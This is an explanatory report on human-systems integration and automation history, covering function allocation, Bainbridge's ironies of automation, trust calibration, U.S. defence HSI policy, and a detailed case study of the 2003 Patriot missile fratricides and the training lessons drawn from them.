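# How people learn to work with AI systems: human-machine teaming compared with earlier human-systems integration

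## Human-systems integration and its basic concepts, from the 1940s to today

Human-systems integration (HSI) is the practice of designing a system together with the people who will staff, operate and maintain it. Throughout the system's life, practitioners plan staffing, selection and training alongside the interface, safety features, hardware and software. The field grew up in the armed forces, around radars, aircraft and control rooms. These were programmed systems, whose behaviour followed rules that designers had written. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training on data.

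Engineers and military planners now often speak of human-machine teams, meaning people and machines that depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. Researchers disagree about whether "team" is the right word. In this report, the operator is the person who uses, supervises or can overrule the machine during the work, whatever their job title. Most concepts that researchers apply to operators of AI systems are older than those systems, and several arose from accidents.

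### Cockpit controls and the Fitts list

During the Second World War, American bomber pilots repeatedly retracted the wheels of aircraft that had already landed. Alphonse Chapanis, a psychologist working for the Army Air Forces, examined the cockpits and found that the controls for the wheels and the wing flaps were close together and felt alike. A tired pilot who reached for the flap control after touchdown could retract the wheels by mistake. Chapanis attached a small rubber wheel to the wheel control and a flap-shaped wedge to the flap control so that pilots could tell them apart by touch in the dark.

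In May 1945 the Army Air Forces set up a Psychology Branch at Wright Field, Ohio, under Paul Fitts. He and a colleague, R. E. Jones, gathered 460 accounts of mistakes with aircraft controls, a kind of mistake that investigators usually classified as "pilot error". In about half of them the pilot had confused one control with another. *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (Fitts, 1947) presented the branch's early work, which was based on the idea that when many competent people make the same mistake with the same equipment, the equipment should be changed. Others had already begun similar work. The history in the National Research Council's *Human-System Integration in the System Development Process* (2007) begins with a human factors group at Bell Laboratories in the late 1930s and includes a British applied psychology unit of 1944.

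Fitts then took on air traffic control. Fitts, Frick and colleagues (1951), in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, advised the board planning America's airways on which jobs to give to people and which to machines, a decision that engineers call function allocation. Their answer included a list of eleven statements, which de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, reprint in full. People, in 1951, surpassed machines at six things:

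- detecting faint light or sound
- perceiving patterns
- improvising and using flexible procedures
- storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts
- reasoning inductively
- exercising judgment

Machines surpassed people at five:

- responding quickly and applying great force smoothly and precisely
- performing repetitive, routine tasks
- storing information briefly and then erasing it completely
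- reasoning deductively, including computation
- doing many different things at once

The human column is out of date. Computers took over bulk storage long ago, and machine-learning systems find patterns and generalise from examples, which is roughly what "reasoning inductively" means. Fitts and his co-authors allowed for such changes. They wrote of "present-day machines" and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build later. They also mentioned that training, cost and the upkeep of skills might affect the choice between human and machine.

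Another objection would hold even if the list were up to date. Sidney Dekker and David Woods, among others, rejected the assumption that a designer can give a task to a machine and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Once a machine does part of the job, the remaining human tasks change, often in ways that nobody planned. De Winter and Dodou still defend the list. They read it as a theory that designers automate a function once a machine performs it better, and they consider that theory simple, general and mostly right. They also cite a 1997 review in which the list and its variants were still the most widely used method of function allocation. The defence is fair, but a theory of which tasks designers automate doesn't predict how the operator's remaining work will change.

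### Levels of automation and supervisory control

The Fitts list assigns each task to one side or the other. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, writing in 1978 about remotely controlled undersea vehicles, replaced that choice with a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the person does the whole job. At level 10 the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anybody. Suppose an air traffic controller has two aircraft on converging courses. Four of the levels would look like this:

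- **Level 2:** the computer lists the turns and climbs that would separate the aircraft. The controller chooses one and gives the order.
- **Level 5:** the computer chooses a turn and sends it to the aircraft if the controller approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer chooses a turn, tells the controller, and sends it unless she stops it in time.
- **Level 7:** the computer sends the turn and tells the controller afterwards.

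If the controller is looking elsewhere, the machine's choice goes through at level 6, whereas at level 5 nothing happens. The Patriot air-defence system, whose crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, had some modes at level 5 or below and others at level 6 or above.

One number per system is too coarse, though. Later researchers, as de Winter and Dodou relate, rated four stages separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. A Mars rover, for example, has some autonomy in driving but almost none in its scientific work. Caldwell, Nyre-Yu and Hill point out in *Advances in Human-Automation Collaboration, Coordination and Dynamic Function Allocation* that a radio signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, so nobody can steer the rover by hand. Drivers on Earth send waypoints and a desired end state, and the rover uses stereo images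 to avoid obstacles on the way. For the scientific work, a large group of scientists picks the targets and engineers check that each task is safe.

In what Sheridan calls supervisory control, the machine acts while the operator sets goals, monitors and intervenes. Military writers describe this operator as "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the machine waits for a person's approval before each action.

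### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

For some decades after the Second World War, engineers tended to model the operator as one more component. Strauch's 2017 retrospective, *Ironies of Automation*, collects examples from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers described a person as a servomechanism or a sequential data processor. In 1979, operators' errors contributed to a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was among those who explained why such systems would make matters worse. Her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, whose title Strauch borrowed, is chiefly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks.

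She argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These amount to monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, taking over or calling someone more experienced.

Operators need practised manual skills to take over from an automatic system. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and in few moves, while a beginner overshoots and oscillates around the target. These skills fade without use, which is known as skill decay, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring automatic controls may control the process like a beginner. They will also have trouble telling whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Because the plant is probably already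 malfunctioning when they take over, they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

Operators also need knowledge, which fades without use in much the same way. People learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and they recall best what they use often. Classroom teaching without practice does not replace this. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Even an operator who knows the plant well needs time to grasp its present state. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has to act within seconds does not have that time.

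Monitoring is difficult because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, as Norman Mackworth showed in vigilance experiments published in 1950. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers may demand a written log, but people can copy down figures without taking them in. Bainbridge thought the worst difficulty arose when the designer had put in a computer because human judgment was not good enough for the decision. The operator then has no sound basis for judging whether the computer decided well, so she called the monitoring task impossible.

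Bainbridge proposed remedies but pointed out problems with several of them. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift or practise on a simulator, but simulators cannot reproduce faults that no one has foreseen. Training should therefore teach general strategies more than set responses. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault hides it until it is beyond control. If the operator has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, even where a faster method exists. This requirement was already demanding for programmed systems. Where a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she saw no role for the operator. The automatic response must be reliable, and if it cannot be made reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody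 should build the plant. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person to intervene, may require the greatest spending on training.

Such doubts predate 1983. In the foreword to the 1951 report, Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, identified as contentious the view that people are extremely poor monitors of machines. Bainbridge added the reasoning that connects the designer's intentions to the operator's predicament. Strauch, who had retired from the US National Transportation Safety Board, counted about 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge by late 2016, and he considered the problems still unsolved. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied Bainbridge's idea to their own discipline, arguing that each of its standard remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can worsen the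 problem it was supposed to reduce.

### Situation awareness, reliance and trust

Pilots coined the term situation awareness, and researchers adopted it to describe what Bainbridge's operator lacks when taking over. Caldwell and colleagues describe three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. Our air traffic controller sees two symbols on a screen, understands that both aircraft are at the same height, and foresees that they will meet in three minutes. She can fail at any of these levels even when the screen is accurate. She also needs a mental model of the software, a working idea of how it behaves and when it fails.

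The out-of-the-loop problem arises when operators supervise an automatic system instead of controlling it themselves. They become slower to notice that it has failed and slower to recover control, partly because their awareness lapses and partly because their skill does. In experiments that Strauch cites, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel found that people detected failures better when controlling a system by hand than when monitoring an automatic one.

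Not all of the early evidence supports this view, as Bainbridge acknowledged. Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young found that manual control gave better results with a single control loop, but that the autopilot gave better results in a busier cockpit simulator. In another experiment, pilots using the autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot left them free to think. Automation seems to help most when the operator has too much to do. The out-of-the-loop problem occurs mainly during long quiet stretches, and good automation produces more of them.

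*Humans and Automation*, a 1997 paper by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, distinguishes the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, for instance by failing to monitor it or by letting its output replace one's own checks, a habit known as automation bias. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present through the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. That looks like disuse, though it may have been the only practice the operators got. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people left working with it, which makes them partly responsible for the other failures.

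John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) gives the standard account of why operators rely too much or too little on automation. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach their goals in a situation that is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as following the machine's advice or leaving it switched on. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. An air traffic controller with twelve aircraft on her screen may follow software she distrusts because she has no time to do otherwise, and on a quiet night she may do by hand work she would trust the software to do.

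Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Too much trust can lead to misuse, and too little to disuse. Lee and See added that a good match on average is not enough. For example, a camera system may identify ships very well in clear weather and poorly in fog. An operator who always trusts it moderately is about right on average but wrong nearly every day, because that is too little trust for clear weather and too much for fog. Lee and See used the term "resolution" for how finely trust follows differences in capability, and they also asked whether trust attaches to the particular function and moment. Experimenters have since measured reliance, but the verbal definitions are enough to show that training and interface design should make trust rise and fall with the machine's ability in the situation at hand, rather than simply increase it.

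Lee and See named three things an operator can base trust on: the machine's performance so far, the process it uses, and its intended purpose. Performance is the easiest to observe but the least useful for anticipating a rare failure, because the record before the failure looks excellent.

### How the research became a requirement

None of this required anyone to build weapons differently. In the 1970s the American services were buying equipment that needed more and better-trained people than they could recruit, and they tended to find this out after delivery. Late in that decade, the Navy responded with a method called HARDMAN, short for hardware versus manpower. Analysts took the existing systems most similar to a planned one, looked up how many people those systems needed and with what training, and adjusted the figures for the new design. This gave them a staffing forecast while the design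 could still change. The forecast was less reliable when the existing systems were less similar to the planned one, and analysts had little to work with when a machine had no predecessor.

The Army went further with MANPRINT (manpower and personnel integration), which made human considerations a standard part of buying equipment. Sources date the programme differently because it had more than one start. The National Research Council says the Army introduced it in 1984. The U.S. Army's *Human Systems Integration* (2014) gives 1986, when General Max Thurman, the vice chief of staff, set up a MANPRINT directorate to deal with what the Army now calls its systematic inattention to human issues. A year later, the Defense Secretary's office adopted the idea for all the services under the name human systems integration. The Army later replaced the name MANPRINT with this one.

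Harold Booher, an engineer turned psychologist, directed MANPRINT from 1986 to 1995. In the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Fellow Profile* of him, he advised newcomers that regulations and specifications are necessary but rarely change a design in any lasting way. He wrote that engineers also need an adviser they trust who understands the particular system they are working on.

By 2007 the National Research Council could point to both failures and successes. Late in one programme, developers of military command vehicles had to drop the requirement that crews work on the move, because the motion made the crews ill. Another project abandoned an air traffic control console before anyone used it, because it was unreasonably complex. The telephone company NYNEX had analysts model a proposed operators' workstation keystroke by keystroke. They found that it would slow the operators down,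 and the council credits the analysis and the decisions that followed with saving $2 million a year. For the Army's Comanche helicopter, the council reports savings of forty times the money spent on HSI, but the Army cancelled the Comanche in 2004, before production, so much of that saving must be an estimate.

The council also listed reasons why systems fail their users. Developers bring in human factors too late, and they treat people as the weak link to "automate away", although people often enable a system to cope with the unexpected. Repeating Bainbridge's argument for the people who sign the contracts, the council warned that automation bought to cut staff can create work, because someone has to monitor the automation as well as the system.

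Practitioners of human-systems integration still lacked a standard measure of progress. Since the 1970s engineers had graded the maturity of hardware on NASA's scale of technology readiness levels, but a project could score well on it even if the crew could not operate the machine. In 2021 the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published a companion standard, HFES 400-2021, with nine human readiness levels. Level 1 is basic research on human characteristics and performance. By level 5 the developers have evaluated prototypes with people in simulations of parts of the task, and by level 9 the system is in service, with continued monitoring of how well people perform with it. The Department of Defense's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025) announced that the department had adopted the scale. A project should advance on both scales at the same pace. If the hardware is at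 level 7 and the human side is at level 3, the project has a problem that the technology scale alone would not have revealed.

### The domains, and a trade between two of them

HSI divides its subject into domains, so that each has specialists. Schwartz, Handley and colleagues, in *Human Systems Integration*, describe the seven that the Defense Department uses:

| Domain | What its specialists work out |
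|---|---|
| Manpower | How many people the system needs to operate, maintain and support it |
| Personnel | Which aptitudes, skills and experience those people must have |
| Training | How they acquire the skills and keep them |
| Human factors engineering | Displays, controls, workspaces and decision aids that suit the users |
| Safety and occupational health | How to prevent accidents, injuries and chronic illness |
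| Force protection and survivability | How people and equipment avoid or withstand attack |
| Habitability | Lighting, temperature, sleeping quarters, food and other living conditions |

The boundaries between domains reflect how organisations divide their offices as much as they reflect logic. The Army's original seven domains listed system safety and health hazards separately and did not include habitability. The British list includes social and organisational matters, and the U.S. Air Force's *HSI Domains* adds the environment. The Air Force also distinguishes manpower from personnel by explaining that manpower concerns the number of "spaces" and personnel concerns finding the "faces" to fill them.

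The word "integration" matters because a decision in one domain creates demands in another. For example, a coastal radar post might have four operators on each watch, one each for following radar tracks, working the camera, talking on the radio, and identifying ships. With four watches, the post needs 16 people. Each job takes three weeks to learn, so initial training takes 48 person-weeks.

The navy now buys software that combines radar and camera data and proposes an identity for each ship. Each watch now needs only two operators, eight in all, and the manpower office reports that it has halved the crew. But each of the eight must now learn all four jobs, which takes twelve weeks, and then spend perhaps four more practising how to notice when the software is wrong and carry on without it. Eight people at sixteen weeks each total 128 person-weeks of training, well over twice the old figure.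 They will also need refresher courses, because their own tracking skill fades when the software does the tracking on ordinary days.

The purchase affects other domains too. Fewer recruits can master four jobs than one, so the personnel specialists have a smaller pool to choose from. Safety is also affected, because the watch now loses half its operators when one is sick. The purchase may still be sensible, since employing eight fewer people frees around 400 person-weeks every year. It goes wrong if the manpower office counts the saving but the training budget stays at 48. Better displays could bring the 128 down, but only if the human factors engineers hear about the staffing decision before the contractor has fixed the design.

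### What is in force in late 2026

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.95, *Human Systems Integration in Defense Acquisition* (1 April 2022), makes HSI compulsory in American defence purchasing. The department's *Human Systems Integration Guidebook* (2022) followed a month later with practical guidance. The Defense Acquisition University's *Human Systems Integration (HSI)* explains that, under the instruction, programme managers must plan for HSI early and throughout the product's life. The aim is the best total performance, people included, for the total cost of ownership. Engineers should describe the intended users early on and divide the system's requirements among hardware, software and people, which makes function allocation a formal part of the programme.

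Instruction 5000.95 still appeared with its original date and no amendments on the department's list of instructions as it stood on 5 September 2026. The department, which has also called itself the Department of War (DoW) since September 2025, has changed related policies. According to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, it replaced its process for setting military requirements on 15 January 2026 and amended its main acquisition instruction on 8 April. The first change affects HSI because, under DAU's guidance, engineers should put human requirements into two documents from the old process, the Initial Capabilities Document and the draft Capability Development Document. Practice was uneven even before the change. Some Army programmes design software closely with soldiers, but contract solicitations often leave out human factors requirements, which gives contractors little reason to address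 them.

The seven domains remain official, and none is specific to machines that learn. The DoW's *Human Systems Integration* page instead lists machine learning and artificial intelligence "for advanced teaming" among the capabilities that the HSI community is still helping to develop.

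## The Patriot missile crews of 2003

Patriot is the U.S. Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and an engagement control station, a van in which an officer and an enlisted assistant run the air battle. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries, and the Air Force controls when they may fire. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

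The Patriot of 2003 was a programmed system, and its crews had the monitoring job that Bainbridge had described twenty years earlier. The case is unusually well documented because John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory and a former air defence officer, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and wrote about it repeatedly after the shootdowns. Much of the public evidence therefore comes from one person, who had warned the Army beforehand and had some reason to feel vindicated.

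### Two firing modes

When the radar detects an object, the software classifies it using its speed, height and flight path, along with identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if the operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless the operator stops it. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes the switch to automatic as trading control, in which the operator hands the engagement to the computer and then has to judge when to take it back.

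In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) recalls learning from one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted Patriot's automatic logic from Safeguard, a system the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone authorized Safeguard to engage, its computer ran the battle. That was reasonable for the opening salvo of a nuclear war, in a region where no friendly aircraft fly. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft, hostile aircraft and missiles share the sky and radar tracks are often ambiguous. Yet its automatic mode still gave operators few points at which they could influence a decision short of stopping it.

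Studies that Hawley took part in before Patriot entered service in 1984 suggested that its automatic logic was too brittle for use against aircraft, meaning that it failed in unusual or ambiguous cases, and the Army first instructed crews not to use it. But in the Gulf War of 1991, Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a person to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. Analysts dispute how many Scuds Patriot destroyed, but the Army came home confident in the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning that the Army was heading for trouble, but it had no effect. The Army then reduced both the experience and the training of Patriot crews. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic engagement the default.

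### The Tornado

At 2.48 am local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent and was a little below 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query to the object and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

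Several safeguards failed at once, according to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types used worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The British board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The Patriot battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The missing codes may have mattered less than the board supposed, since a transponder without power would presumably not have answered that query either.

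The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The board thought this picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds, while the Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. The figures may measure different intervals, but neither Hawley nor the ministry says so. The difference matters because the British board believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with a minute could have waited for that, which was hardly possible in ten seconds. In either case, the crew had been trained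 to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. U.S. Central Command concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Kahn and colleagues report that in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator confirmed a wrong identification, so the automatic mode may not explain both shootdowns. This fits the British account of the Tornado shootdown, in which the Patriot crew launched the missile. If the system was in semi-automatic mode then, the crew could have refused to fire but had no apparent reason to.

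### The F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. More than 1,000 aircraft were flying over Iraq each day, and Navy pilots were also worried about the Patriots. Before a Patriot killed him near Karbala on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White, who flew an F/A-18 from a carrier, had named the missiles among his main concerns in his last e-mail home (UPI, 2003).

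By then commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode and select targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters wanted the batteries to prepare and gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order removed the only thing preventing a launch, and the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush.

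The interceptor, a PAC-3, carries its own seeker for the last part of its flight and destroys its target by hitting it. There was no ballistic missile, and the seeker found White's aircraft instead. The false track was of a known type. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when several Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into the track of a nonexistent missile.

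Central Command's summary, as reported by The Washington Post (2004), gave a different account of the error, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. On either account, the three groups were all looking at output from the same kind of radar and software, so they were not three independent checks.

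Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units in the campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two, or 18 per cent, were the shootdowns of the Tornado and the F/A-18. Ding includes the F-16 and counts three incidents in 12. These proportions measure how often a decision to fire was wrong, though from very few cases. The risk to a passing aircraft was far lower, given the number of flights. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required its own approval for each shot, a process that is often too slow against a ballistic missile. No more ballistic missiles came, so the restriction's effect on missile defence is unknown.

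### Undisciplined automation and the HSI record

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, the home of Army air defence, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing staff and watching crews train. They told Vane that the trouble had begun years earlier with "undisciplined automation", in which designers automated whatever they could and left the remaining tasks to the crew. This is close to what Parasuraman and Riley called abuse. According to Hawley, designers and testers had paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the machine and crew would be together.

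Operational tests had shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault in later software, and the crews' training and procedures did not warn them about it. Everyone assumed that operators would catch the errors, but no test had checked whether they could. Units also often put inexperienced people in the key positions.

The Army's MANPRINT programme should have caught this. It began shortly after Patriot entered service, and its specialists had assessed the system for about 20 years. The Army manager responsible for Patriot's capabilities asked Hawley how they could have missed so much, and Hawley reviewed the available assessments and test reports.

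He found that the early assessments dealt mainly with controls, displays and symbols, the subjects of the military's human engineering standard, and relied heavily on questionnaires for experienced users. These methods suited the original Patriot, which was only a step beyond the older Hawk missile system. As the software took over more of the engagement, the crew's job became supervisory control, but the assessments barely changed. They did not cover whether crews could still control the system effectively or how much expertise that would take. They also did not mention the Three Mile Island accident or the Navy's shootdown of an Iranian airliner in 1988, although human factors researchers had written about both at length.

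Some of the problems of 2003 had appeared in earlier test results. The usual response was to call them isolated training issues that the schools or units could fix later, but mostly nobody did. Hawley criticizes his own profession for this, along with the contractor and the Army's developers and testers. He acknowledges that somebody may have noticed the problems, but the assessments he could find don't discuss them.

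One reason he gives is the division of HSI into domains. A change in automation required different training, as the new software did at the coastal radar post described earlier, but neither the human factors specialists nor the training specialists took responsibility for linking the two. Another reason is that the Army's testers classified soldiers' performance as support, separate from the system's performance.

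The most convincing reason is that when a test revealed a training fault, the evaluators could inform the commands in charge of training but could not require a plan for correcting it. For a hardware or software fault, the programme manager had to produce such a plan before the Army would release the equipment. Training problems were therefore likely to persist however well the analysts described them.

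### Rote drills and expertise

The Army's board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain why drills suit only some of a crew's work. Setting up a battery is a fixed sequence in which each step is right or wrong. In an air battle, the next step depends on what the last one revealed, and different sequences can lead to the same good result. A trainee can therefore pass a test on every separate task without understanding the battle as a whole.

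In the Tornado case, a crew trained by drill would respond to the symbol for an anti-radiation missile with a series of actions that ends in a launch. An expert might also ask whether Iraq had such a missile, whether a coalition aircraft was due on that route, and whether the track was still behaving like a missile. Asking those questions requires knowledge of the enemy, the airspace and the software's weak points, and the confidence to delay.

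Such expertise takes time. Hawley and his co-authors cite an estimate of 5,000 hours of practice, about two years of full-time work, to turn a novice into an entry-level expert at any complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000. They compared the Army's training with that for two similar jobs:

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| U.S. Patriot control officer | About 8 months |
| U.S. Patriot enlisted assistant | About 9 months, with over half of the initial course spent on maintenance |
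| Israeli Patriot control officer | At least 31 months, including service in a unit |
| U.S. air traffic controller (en route) | 28 to 40 months |

The American Patriot figures are minimums, since some trainees spent longer in their units before qualifying. Israeli operators also took regular practical examinations and came off alert duty if they failed. The comparison shows that the U.S. Army was unusual, but not how much it would have gained from longer training, because the report gives no error rates for any of the four groups. It also does not claim that the Israelis or the air traffic authorities had found the right length of training.

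Hawley and his co-authors were more definite about the kind of practice crews need. Trainees should work through realistic scenarios with an expert beside them who explains why each decision was good or bad. The scenarios have to change, because after about three uses trainees recognise them and act on what they know is coming. For the same reason, adding the two 2003 accidents to the syllabus would mainly teach crews to recognise those two accidents. Instructors should also tell crews where the software is unreliable and let them see it fail, so that their trust varies with the situation, as Lee and See recommended. Hawley's group was not sure that even well-prepared crews could adjust their trust this way in combat.

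Automation makes practice harder to get. Operators of older systems began with simple engagements done by hand and built up to difficult ones, but a Patriot trainee sees tracks the software has already sorted and may never learn to sort them. The paper leaves open whether crews should first learn on less automated equipment.

### The PDB-6 test and what the Army changed

In 2006 the Army tested Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software package meant to correct many of the faults of 2003. It tested the software together with a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, similar in concept to the room from which a Navy cruiser fights. The centre was supposed to give the people deciding whether to fire a better picture than two soldiers in a van could have.

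Hawley's team watched the test unit train from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. The unit completed the scheduled training events, but its crews did not reach the required performance. Instructors gave poor feedback and spent too little time on air battles. During the test, organisers rewrote many events to work around what the crews could not do. Even so, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost tracks and broken network links, though Hawley gives no count.

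The recurrence reflects badly on the Army but is limited evidence about PDB-6. Hawley points out that when crews are badly trained, a test cannot separate the quality of the software from the ability of its operators. The new software and the coordination centre might have worked well with competent crews. The Army had identified inadequate training as a cause of deaths in 2003, yet three years later it sent another inadequately trained unit to test the remedy. Its evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided. The request to release the software nevertheless mostly passed over the human performance problems, and the MANPRINT team came under heavy pressure to support it.

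One improvement is a new control called Weapon Safe, described in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). It blocks automatic launches until an operator explicitly consents, so crews no longer need to put launchers on standby and remember what "ready" means. The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army now accepts that Patriot can be wrong.

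The Army only partly reformed its training. Hawley's team and the Air Defense School gave soldiers from an operational unit a trial course with expert instructors and repeated, supervised practice, and the results were good. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team thought mattered more. It also didn't keep soldiers in the same job long enough to become proficient. After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's chief tester said the system required expertise beyond the Army's training standard, the same finding as in 2006. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still not substantially longer and that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

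### Other explanations for the shootdowns

The Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case. It held that the director had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley called this hindsight and thought the reprimand unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The director's order was a mistake, but another director could easily have made it, because a workaround less than two weeks old had made a phrase that sounds like an order to prepare mean "fire". The Army later removed this risk for everyone by introducing Weapon Safe, which supports Hawley's view.

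Ding, a political scientist, looks further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Under its usual "waterfall" method, officials fixed the requirements, a contractor designed and built the system, and operators tried it out near the end, when changes were slow and expensive. Hawley told him of an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the interface anyway. Patriot's trouble with IFF had also shown up in training exercises before the war, and a Defense Science Board task force was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix.

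Ding's best example is from 1991, when a Patriot at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in its software, which grew the longer the computer ran, caused the failure. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without restarting it. Closer contact with the crews could have corrected that assumption.

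Ding's account of 2003 is less complete. He argues that more experienced operators could hardly have reduced the risk, because the IFF problems left them too little time and information. That is plausible for the battery that fired at a false track, but less so for the Tornado if the British board was right that the Patriot crew had a minute and that waiting would probably have changed the classification. Training could also have addressed the tactical director's confusion about the firing mode. Ding's evidence on Patriot relies heavily on Hawley, so it does not independently confirm Hawley's account. His wider comparison sets three accidents against one success, an Air Force flight-planning tool developed with constant user feedback, and that tool does not have to identify targets in seconds.

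The Navy's Aegis system is a better comparison because it does much the same job as Patriot. It tracks aircraft and missiles from a ship and can fire without human action if the crew sets it to. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services organised their crews around opposite assumptions. The Army made automatic engagement the default and trained crews to trust it. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when the software could do it alone. A 1991 training manual warned them that the IFF equipment might be malfunctioning.

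That arrangement did not prevent a worse accident on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes, while fighting Iranian boats, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacker. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people can misread correct information from a machine, especially under stress. Ding puts more of the blame on the display, which showed the aircraft's height but not whether it was rising or falling, so sailors had to compare readings during a fight. An engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully during development for an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

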